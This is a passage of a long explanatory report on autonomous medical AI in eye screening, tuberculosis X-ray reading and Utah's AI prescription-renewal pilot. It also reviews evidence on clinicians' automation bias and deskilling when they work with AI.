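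The main argument for letting AI give results without a clinician is that many patients would otherwise have no test. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, and this damage (diabetic retinopathy) can cause blindness if untreated. Around 2018, only half of people with poorly controlled diabetes had the recommended yearly eye check, according to *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*. Some found the visit too expensive or hard to arrange, and others had no specialist nearby.

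A less accurate test can find more disease if more people take it. Suppose 240 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that a specialist should see. If half of the 1,000 visit a specialist who makes no mistakes, about 120 of the 240 get a diagnosis. Software that detects 87% of cases and examines all 1,000 people finds about 209. It also raises false alarms, but a specialist examines those patients and can correct the result before anyone treats them. The argument is much weaker where a clinician could have read the same image that day.

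### Diabetic eye screening

IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty to win FDA authorisation, in April 2018. A trained member of staff, who need not be a clinician, photographs both retinas, and the software checks whether the images are good enough to interpret. If they aren't, staff try again, sometimes after using drops to widen the pupils, and refer the patient to an eye specialist if that fails. For usable images, the software reports either more than mild retinopathy, which means a referral, or a negative result, which means another test in a year. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes this as screening rather than final diagnosis, and notes that the manufacturer, unusually, takes on the liability.

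The evidence for authorisation came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. The software's results were compared with a more thorough examination than most patients get, in which certified photographers also took wide-field photographs and scans of each retina and a specialist reading centre graded them. The software could interpret the images of 96.1% of participants, and its specificity was 90.7%. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, so about one in eight people with more than mild disease would have received a false all-clear. Only 198 participants had disease that advanced, so the sensitivity estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval (81.8% to 91.2%) extends below the trial's 85% target.

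#### Accuracy in ordinary clinics

Results since then vary widely. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a pooled sensitivity of 95.3% and specificity of 92.1% for AI systems in real-world use. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that a system that gave results on the spot at nine primary care sites in Thailand had 91.4% sensitivity for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients.

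In a Dutch test of IDx-DR, the software's measured sensitivity depended greatly on the definition of disease. Three retinal specialists graded the same photographs on two scales. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that sensitivity for disease needing referral was 91% on one scale and 68% on the other. The negative predictive value was at least 97% on both, because few of the patients had disease that needed referral.

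The most worrying recent results come from *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, which tested an AI system on 686 eyes at a community health centre in India. The system's sensitivity was 78.9% for disease needing referral and only 26.5% for swelling at the centre of the retina. For retinopathy of any grade, the paper gives a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7%. The two figures must have been swapped, because the AI found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189. The true sensitivity was therefore about 65%.

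In the same study, human graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes impossible to grade, but the AI's image-quality check rejected only four. Of the 50, 21 had a cataract, a clouding of the lens that can hide the retina from the camera. Patients whose retinas were hard to see but whose images passed the check got a result when they should have gone to a specialist.

Many accuracy studies can't detect this failure because they exclude poor images. The review of follow-up appointments cites a count of nearly 31 studies that excluded ungradable images. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study of an offline system in Liberia, also measured accuracy only in patients with gradable images. These studies show how well the AI reads clear images, but a clinic also needs to know what happens to patients whose images can't be graded.

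#### From referral to specialist

The evidence that autonomous screening gets more people examined is stronger. In ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given a conventional referral and some education. Of the patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye-care provider. In Rwanda, 51.5% of patients who got the AI-supported result immediately attended their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist* reports both sets of figures.

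Many patients still don't see the specialist. If 64% of the 209 people flagged in the invented example went to their appointments, 134 would be seen, compared with 120 without AI. A long waiting list for eye appointments could erase that small advantage. The gain would be much larger in a group like the ACCESS controls, only about a fifth of whom had any examination.

### Tuberculosis screening

The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts autonomous reading of chest X-rays for tuberculosis. The software, called computer-aided detection, gives each X-ray a score for signs of the disease. If the score reaches a threshold, the person gives a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the tuberculosis bacterium. If the score is below the threshold, the person usually needs no further test.

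The WHO (2021) recommendation covers people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO already advises tuberculosis screening. It allows programmes to use the software "in place of human readers" of digital chest X-rays, for both screening and triage. Screening means X-raying people who have not sought care, and triage means deciding which people with symptoms or other warning signs need the sputum test. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low, but WHO (2025), its guideline on tuberculosis and other illnesses, lists the recommendation as "maintained".

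The original analysis covered three products, whose makers had released new versions by June 2025. That month WHO approved six products, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a repost of WHO's statement by EATG, a European HIV patient group. The recommendation still does not cover children under 15, and *Advancing CAD for Paediatric Tuberculosis on Chest X-Rays* describes software for them as still needing development and validation.

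#### Why each programme needs its own threshold

A score of 50 from one product may not mean the same as a 50 from another product, or from the next version of the same one. The right threshold also depends on the population, because old scars from healed tuberculosis can look like active disease. A threshold that works among young factory workers may flag far too many older people who have had tuberculosis before.

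The right threshold also depends on how many sputum tests the programme can afford. The table uses invented figures for a programme that X-rays 10,000 people, 100 of whom have tuberculosis. The programme has 1,600 sputum tests and uses them in the order people arrive. For simplicity, the tests are always right.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the AI | 90% | 80% |
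| Specificity of the AI | 70% | 85% |
| People flagged | 3,060 | 1,565 |
| Flagged people with tuberculosis | 90 | 80 |
| Cases confirmed with 1,600 tests | about 47 | 80 |

The less sensitive setting finds far more tuberculosis because the programme can test everyone the software flags at that setting. If the programme had 3,100 sputum tests, the lower, more sensitive threshold would be better. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) likewise concludes that the software's value depends on threshold calibration, clinic workflow and confirmatory testing capacity, as well as accuracy.

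A narrow test also leaves other disease undiagnosed. If the 58-year-old man with the cough had his X-ray in a tuberculosis programme, his tumour might produce a low score, and he would go home. It might instead produce a high score, but after a negative sputum test he could still go home without anyone having read his suspicious X-ray. A programme that relies on the software needs a rule for people who have a high score and no tuberculosis.

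### Prescription renewal in Utah

Utah is testing autonomous AI on a treatment decision. A system from the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, July 2026) reported that the state waived its requirements for the pilot and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or the old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. The AI then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines,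 allergies, recent illness and any overdue laboratory tests. If everything fits the guidelines, the AI sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, labeled as AI-generated. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, it passes the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

The AI is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can renew only the 192 drugs on an agreed list, none of them injectable. The list includes many low-risk drugs, such as antihistamines and vitamin D, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. A change in kidney function or a new heart problem can make a routine renewal of these three drugs dangerous.

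Physician review decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Humans review every request in phase one and supervise the system in the later phases. Even then, requests that the AI does not approve go to a physician, so the pilot is more like the release of normal X-rays than like eye screening.

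Other accounts of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes advance review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be much stricter. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two, which would be looser. The difference matters because 250 patients are very few for 192 drugs. If physicians found no seriously harmful renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and most drugs on the list would have come up at most twice. The agreement lists what to measure in each phase but sets no threshold for moving to the next.

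#### Results so far

The published results all come from phase one, which was still running seven months after the start. The state released the first five months of data in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests and passed the other 28 to a physician.

Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second physician then reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, which could only raise the agreement rate. Physicians thought 31% of the cases that the AI passed on had not needed to be passed on.

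Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, the same weakness seen earlier with g-AMIE. If a patient forgot to mention that she had started taking ibuprofen every day, the physician and the AI would probably make the same mistake, and this would count as agreement. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot.

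The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's three-month update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, but the office believes the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The office also says it does not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

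#### The dispute over removing physicians

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American College of Physicians (ACP) similarly objected that a refill request can lead a doctor to notice a worsening condition. Its letter adds that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

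The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every decision. This was a fair answer about safety in April, but the board objected mainly to the later phases. A better answer is in Doctronic's proposal, which says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Where that is true, the AI's questions may be more thorough than the check they replace. A trial could settle this by comparing missed doses, side effects and hospital visits under the AI and under clinics' usual practice.

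The state later dropped two drugs from the list and kept the pilot, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October 2026 it also let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician reviews these in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then checks at least 10% a month. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello had warned of "scope creep" in Utah. She meant changes that a vendor makes to a tool after approval, whereas Nolla has a separate agreement for low-risk drugs, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews. Still, Utah let AI write new prescriptions before anyone had published results from renewals that AI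 issued alone.

### What the three tasks have in common

The tasks are narrow in similar ways, although none of them meets every condition fully.

| Condition | Diabetic eye screening | Tuberculosis screening | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | Is there more than mild retinopathy? | Are there signs of tuberculosis? | Can this patient stay on this drug and dose? |
| Defined population | People with diabetes and no known retinopathy | People aged 15 and over where WHO advises screening | Utah patients with a prescription for a listed drug |
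| Option to refuse | Poor images lead to a referral | Staff can repeat a poor X-ray | Unclear cases go to a physician |
| Confirmatory step | Eye examination after a positive result | Sputum test after a positive result | None after approval, unless the pharmacist objects |
| Slow or recoverable error | Mostly, if the patient returns next year | Partly, since a missed patient can infect others | Depends on the drug |

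The confirmatory step protects patients only from false alarms. A patient whose retinopathy the software misses is not examined again until the next screening, so her safety depends on the disease progressing slowly and on her coming back. The safety case therefore depends on yearly screening as much as on the software's sensitivity, and a clinic that tests patients once and loses track of them can't rely on evidence from a clinic that tests them every year.

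In Utah, the main risk is a wrong approval. An unnecessary referral to a physician takes some time, but a wrong approval lets the patient get the drug without a further check comparable to an eye examination or a sputum test. The choice of drugs therefore matters much more than the overall agreement rate. A serious bleed from a blood thinner may be harder to put right than a month of unneeded antihistamine, which is easily corrected.

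The option to refuse a case is useful only if the software uses it. In the Indian study, the AI could refuse eyes, but it refused only 4 of the 50 that it should have.

### A hard case: the inpatient chest X-ray

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. A nurse has just passed a feeding tube through her nose, and a doctor orders a chest X-ray to check its position. The image may also show whether the pneumonia is spreading and whether she has fluid around her lungs, a collapsed lung or a tumour no one knew about.

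Software that reports this X-ray without a clinician has to answer all of these questions, each with its own threshold. ChestLink, for example, checks for 75 findings. If a system checked for that many with 99% specificity for each, and its errors were independent, it would report at least one false finding on 53% of normal X-rays. Raising the thresholds would reduce the false alarms but miss more disease. The population is also hard to define, because inpatients include people on ventilators, people who have just had surgery and people who can't sit up for a clear image.

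A bigger problem is how quickly an error can cause harm. If the software reports that the tube is in the stomach when it is in a lung, the nurse may start the feed within minutes, and liquid food in the lung can kill. There is no yearly repeat to catch the error and no routine second test before the feed begins. The main argument for autonomy is also weaker here, because a hospital has doctors who can look at the image, even if the one on duty at night is not a radiologist.

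A hospital could still automate part of the answer to a single question about this X-ray, such as whether the feeding tube is in the right place. Software that checks only this has a fairly well-defined patient population and can withhold a result when the tip of the tube isn't visible. A false warning that the tube is in the wrong place delays a feed while somebody looks again, but a false assurance can be fatal. The hospital could therefore let the software issue warnings by itself and require a clinician to look at the image before anyone starts the feed.

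## Whether clinicians catch the AI's errors

Requiring a clinician to look at a feeding-tube X-ray protects the patient only if the clinician notices when the software has mistaken a tube in the lung for one in the stomach. Every arrangement with a human in the loop depends on the human catching such errors. A radiologist who always agrees with the software delays the report without making the patient any safer.

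### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias can lead a clinician to act on a wrong alert (an error of commission) or to miss disease that the AI did not flag (an error of omission). *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) attributes both errors to people trusting the computer over their own judgment. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she sends a healthy woman for a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow. She makes an error of omission if she sees that the software gave a man's chest X-ray a low score, only glances at the image, and signs it as normal when he has disease.

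The distinction between following wrong advice and missing disease blurs when the software comments on every case. If it gives a cancer a 5% risk, a clinician who believes the figure does both. For the patient, it matters more whether the error is a false alarm or false reassurance, because a false alarm leads to further tests and some worry, while false reassurance can delay treatment by months.

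Clinicians also avoid errors of commission more easily than errors of omission, just as they catch a false finding in an AI draft more easily than a missing one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, argues that in diagnosis generally, a doctor can inspect a flagged region with little effort, whereas checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended cases, and no trial has tested it.

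### How much disease both miss

A short formula gives the share of disease that gets past both the software and the clinician:

Disease missed by both = the AI's miss rate × the chance that the clinician also misses the disease when the AI has missed it

Suppose the AI misses 20% of cancers. If the clinician catches three-quarters of those, 5% of all cancers go unnoticed (20% × 25%). If she catches only a quarter, 15% go unnoticed (20% × 75%), so three times as many people with cancer get a false all-clear even though the software is the same.

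The clinician's ordinary miss rate is correct in the formula only if her misses are unrelated to the AI's. If a radiologist and the software each missed 20% of cancers, only 4% would then be missed by both (20% × 20%). But a faint tumour can be hard for both to detect, and the radiologist may search less carefully when the software flags nothing.

*Automation bias in action*, an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, measured how AI prompts affect readers' detection of cancers that the AI misses. Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted mammograms with and without the prompts. According to Sánchez, the test set had 60 examinations and deliberately included far more AI errors than a reader would normally meet. Without prompts, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with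 39% with prompts.

If the AI misses 20% of cancers, readers who catch 71% of those leave 5.8% of all cancers missed by both, and readers who catch 39% leave 12.2%. About half of that 12.2% would then come from the difficulty of the cancers and the rest from how readers respond to the software.

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie) reports that, on mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze less often and for less time when they used the AI. They therefore probably missed at least some of these cancers because they never looked at them properly, rather than because they saw and dismissed them. False prompts did much less damage. Readers kept good specificity despite them, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The study had only ten readers, so the 39% is a rough figure, but the study is the most direct measurement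 available of the second factor in the formula.

### Why clinicians go along with the software

Clinicians learn to trust software mainly from the cases it gets right, and some of that trust is justified. If a system was right about the last 200 images, that is useful information. But it is little help in telling whether the system is wrong about the current image.

Trust can fall again if the mistakes are frequent and easy to see. Rainey and colleagues showed 94 radiographers and radiography students X-rays of arms and hands along with the output of a real AI model, which was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations in the pool. The participants' trust fell during the study, even though the researchers never told them the right answers. But in an experiment described by Digital Health Insights, doctors failed to notice an AI's classification errors despite evidence in front of them. They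 also failed to notice that a treatment was useless, although they could see that their patients had not healed. They did no better than lay people in an earlier version of the experiment.

In screening, this kind of learning is very slow because disease is rare. Radiologists in MASAI found about one cancer for every 5,000 readings of low-scoring examinations. A reader who stopped searching such images would be right almost every time, and might not hear of a missed cancer until two years later, if at all. Thomas Dratsch, who led the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, told Imaging Technology News (2023) that the bias is a concern in screening because the work is repetitive and standardised.

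Time pressure adds to the problem, because departments often buy AI to read faster. The registry entry for a trial of doctors using ChatGPT, reproduced by MedPath, lists heavy workloads, financial incentives that favour speed, and fatigue on long shifts among the likely causes. The obvious way for a hurried reader to save time is to spend less of it on images that the software marks as clear.

The same entry lists "diffusion of responsibility". A radiologist who thinks of the software as a second reader may search less carefully, as people sometimes do when a colleague will check their work. Dratsch suggested that users who feel accountable for their own decisions show less automation bias. But accountability may reduce errors of omission more than errors of commission. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may well order a scan she considers pointless because the software's flag is on record.

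Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view, especially if the recommendation came with a language model's explanation.

Human advice can mislead doctors in the same way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. People often follow confident advice when they are unsure, and AI supplies a lot of it very quickly.

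### What happened when researchers supplied wrong advice

In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table uses the figures in Sánchez.

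| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. With correct suggestions (middle column), the least experienced did almost as well as the most experienced, so a department that looked only at cases where its AI was right would see hardly any difference between the groups.

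Because these figures compare right advice with wrong advice, they combine the harm of a wrong suggestion with the loss of the help a right one would have given. The harm alone is probably smaller than the 60-percentage-point drop in the first row.

#### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI product and once without. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery, and one in the brain can burst and kill. In ten of the scans, the product had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

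The effect depended almost entirely on experience. Without AI, the three least experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings that the harmless structure was not an aneurysm. When they saw the AI's false mark, they were certain in seven. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times, up from nine. The three board-certified radiologists without a neuroradiology qualification were certain in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, a change that could be due to chance. The three neuroradiologists were certain in 19 readings both times.

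The AI also helped readers find aneurysms. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. The beginners' sensitivity rose most, from 69% to 100%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. The drop in specificity could be due to chance in such a small study, but it is consistent with their extra follow-up scans.

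The readers' comments support several of the suggested causes. Readers said that having AI results encourages complacency. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of possible legal consequences. Many also assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the product to miss very little, so they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed. Kim and colleagues' study focused on false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the neuroradiologists would have been as steady when the software missed a real aneurysm.

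The eye-tracking study gives some reason to doubt it. Its readers were highly experienced and coped well with false prompts, yet they missed many more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Practice may explain the difference. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. If software with a hypothetical 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity examined 1,000 people, it would flag 19 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 98 without one. Specialists who used it would reject false alarms every week and become good at it, but they would meet a missed aneurysm only once in every 1,000 scans. Experience may therefore protect clinicians better against accepting false alarms than against overlooking what the AI missed, although no study has tested enough readers, at different levels of experience, on both kinds of error to establish this.

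#### Management decisions in breast imaging

A wrong AI risk estimate can affect what doctors do even when they describe the lesion correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The estimates were deliberately wrong for about half of the residents. The residents gave a BI-RADS rating and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan in a few months.

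With wrong estimates, the share of correct management decisions fell from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct BI-RADS ratings fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that management is more vulnerable than classification. The figures are only weak evidence for this, because the researchers did not test whether the 17-point fall differs from the 11-point fall.

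The contrast between junior and senior residents is much stronger. The seniors, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, made the right management decision in 90.7% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 89.3% when it was wrong. The juniors' rate fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When a description pointed to cancer and the AI put the risk too low, the juniors managed only 48% of cases correctly, compared with 92% when the estimate was right.

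The juniors had some doubts about the AI's wrong estimates, but evidently not enough to reject them. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence was 3 for wrong estimates and 4 for right ones, compared with 1 and 5 for the seniors. However, the cases were text vignettes with no images, and because the patients were invented and had no biopsy results, the correct answer was the one two radiologists had agreed on.

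#### Doctors with training in AI

Training might help if inexperience is part of the problem. In a randomised trial published in NEJM AI in 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, or ignore them and use ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

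Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports an average score of 84.9% for doctors given error-free suggestions and 73.3% for those given the flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

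The averages understate the effect of a single wrong answer, because three of the six cases in the second group contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Also, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service of the journal's publisher.

The trial shows that AI errors can still mislead doctors who have taken a course of this kind. It can't show whether the course helped, since it had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the 11.6-point difference in average scores may be because the second group didn't get correct AI help on the three flawed cases.

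Researchers have found similar patterns in other fields. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using a decision-support tool were right 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong. They also felt somewhat more confident with the tool, but their confidence did not vary with whether its suggestion was correct.

### How far the experiments apply to practice

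Defenders of clinician review can fairly point out that the researchers planted far more errors than a clinician would meet at work. In Dratsch's experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. In MASAI's AI group, about eight women in 1,000 had a cancer at screening or before the next round. If an AI missed a fifth of those cancers, it would give false reassurance in fewer than two examinations in 1,000. Several of the experiments also used invented advice instead of a working product. None of the decisions affected a patient, and radiologists may look harder when a real patient is waiting for the result.

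The experiments' high error rate means that nobody can multiply a figure like 19.8% by the number of mammograms in a national programme, but clinicians don't necessarily catch a larger share of errors in practice. Participants in the study by Rainey and colleagues lost trust in software that was often wrong. A clinician whose software is wrong twice in 1,000 cases has much less reason to be suspicious, so she may be more likely to miss an error. The experiments therefore present wrong advice far more often than clinicians meet it in practice, but they could overstate or understate how often clinicians accept it.

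AI has also improved results overall. MASAI and PRAIM both found more cancers with AI, and MASAI did so without an increase in interval cancers beyond its accepted limit. RSNA (2025) describes another eye-tracking experiment, in which radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their attention on suspicious areas. This conflicts less with the British eye-tracking study than it seems to, because marks that draw a reader's eyes to suspicious areas will improve her reading if the cancer is there, but may worsen it if the cancer is somewhere the software left unmarked.

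A programme can therefore benefit from AI even if its readers show strong automation bias. The table shows a hypothetical group of 100 women with breast cancer, in which the AI misses 20 of the cancers. The rates at which readers catch those 20 come from the British eye-tracking study. The rates for the other 80 are invented, on the assumption that readers find more cancers when the software points to them.

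| | Reader alone | Reader with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 20 cancers the AI misses | 14 (71%) | 8 (39%) |
| Found among the 80 cancers the AI flags | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Total found | 78 | 84 |

The reader misses six cancers because of automation bias and finds 12 more because of the AI's marks, a net gain of six. But the gains and losses fall on different women, and some of those whose cancers are missed would have been correctly diagnosed without the software. The net effect also depends on how many cancers the AI misses. If it missed 40 of the 100 and the percentages stayed the same, the reader would find about 76 alone and 73 with the AI. On these assumptions, AI stops helping once it misses roughly a third of cancers. A test set with an unusually high number of AI errors can therefore make a useful product look harmful, and a hospital could fail to notice that its software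 has deteriorated past that threshold.

A screening trial can measure this balance because it records what happens to real women under the whole arrangement, but it can't easily measure how many of the AI's misses the readers caught. An experiment can measure that more easily because the researchers know the right answer to every case, though it can't measure the balance in practice. If the same readers also work without AI, as they did in the aneurysm and eye-tracking studies, researchers can attribute a difference to the software with some confidence. Experiments with invented advice, like Dratsch's, show that clinicians are susceptible to what they believe is an AI's opinion, but don't estimate how often this harms patients.

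Studies of ordinary practice could fill the gap, but the few that exist have mixed results. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated readings of electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners, which carry real risks.

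*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients and compares doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A computer program trained to tell the two kinds of note apart did little better than guessing. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. It is decent evidence against copying, but the notes would also have looked alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

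Readers in MASAI and PRAIM often overruled the AI's alerts, so accepting alerts uncritically is evidently not the main risk for experienced screening readers. It is harder to rule out that they overlook cancers because the AI raised no alert. PRAIM's readers could see which examinations the AI had tagged normal and found few cancers among them, although selection or chance could explain that.

Sánchez points out that the evidence of benefit comes from large randomised trials, while the evidence of harm comes from small or weakly designed studies. This imbalance may reflect what researchers chose to fund and measure, since trials usually have enough participants to detect a benefit but seldom enough to detect a harm. A hospital would need to know how often its own clinicians catch cases the AI has missed before it could count their review as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes. Neither MASAI's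 overall results nor Dratsch's experiment can provide that rate.

### Skill after months of working with AI

The experiments so far measured how clinicians respond to a single piece of advice. Regular use of AI might also change how well they work without it. If they come to rely on the software to find abnormalities, they may gradually get worse at searching, which would make them even less likely to catch what it misses.

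The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen in real time. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI clearly raises this rate while switched on. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%, though the gain in the first was mostly in small growths.

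In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI. The researchers compared those from the three months before the centres introduced AI software with those from the three months after.

| | Before the centres introduced AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| With at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

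The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

Whether AI caused the fall is much less certain. Nobody randomly assigned centres or doctors to start using the software, and no group of similar endoscopists carried on without it over the same months. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or some other change at the centres may have contributed. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have been less attentive on days without AI because they had come to expect its help, and that could disappear after a week or two of working unaided. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall would continue, level off or reverse.

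An individual endoscopist would probably not notice such a change. The 648 later procedures average about 34 per doctor. A doctor would find adenomas in about ten of those patients at the old rate and about eight at the new rate. Only pooled figures from many doctors, on procedures without AI, can distinguish that difference from chance.

This kind of loss matters most to patients when the software is unavailable or misses something. While the software is working well, the gains in the randomised trials (about 9 and 14 points) are larger than the loss in Poland. If doctors who are used to AI do worse without it, later trials that compare their work with and without AI will also overstate what the software adds.

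A doctor who sees the software mark a flat, pale growth she would have overlooked may also learn to recognise the next one herself. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for both learning and deskilling in a pragmatic prospective trial, the closest study to a replication of the Polish one. A prospective design answers part of the objection to the Polish study, since researchers can decide what to compare before they have results. The Norwegian researchers also included endoscopists with different levels of experience. The Polish doctors had all learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, so their results cannot show how well a trainee who has always had the software would manage without it.

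## Whether a different division of work does better

The experiments on automation bias give hospitals little reason to assume that clinicians will catch whatever the AI misses. A hospital could train its clinicians to check more carefully. It could also change who does what, so that fewer decisions depend on a clinician judging the AI's advice.

### When two do better than one

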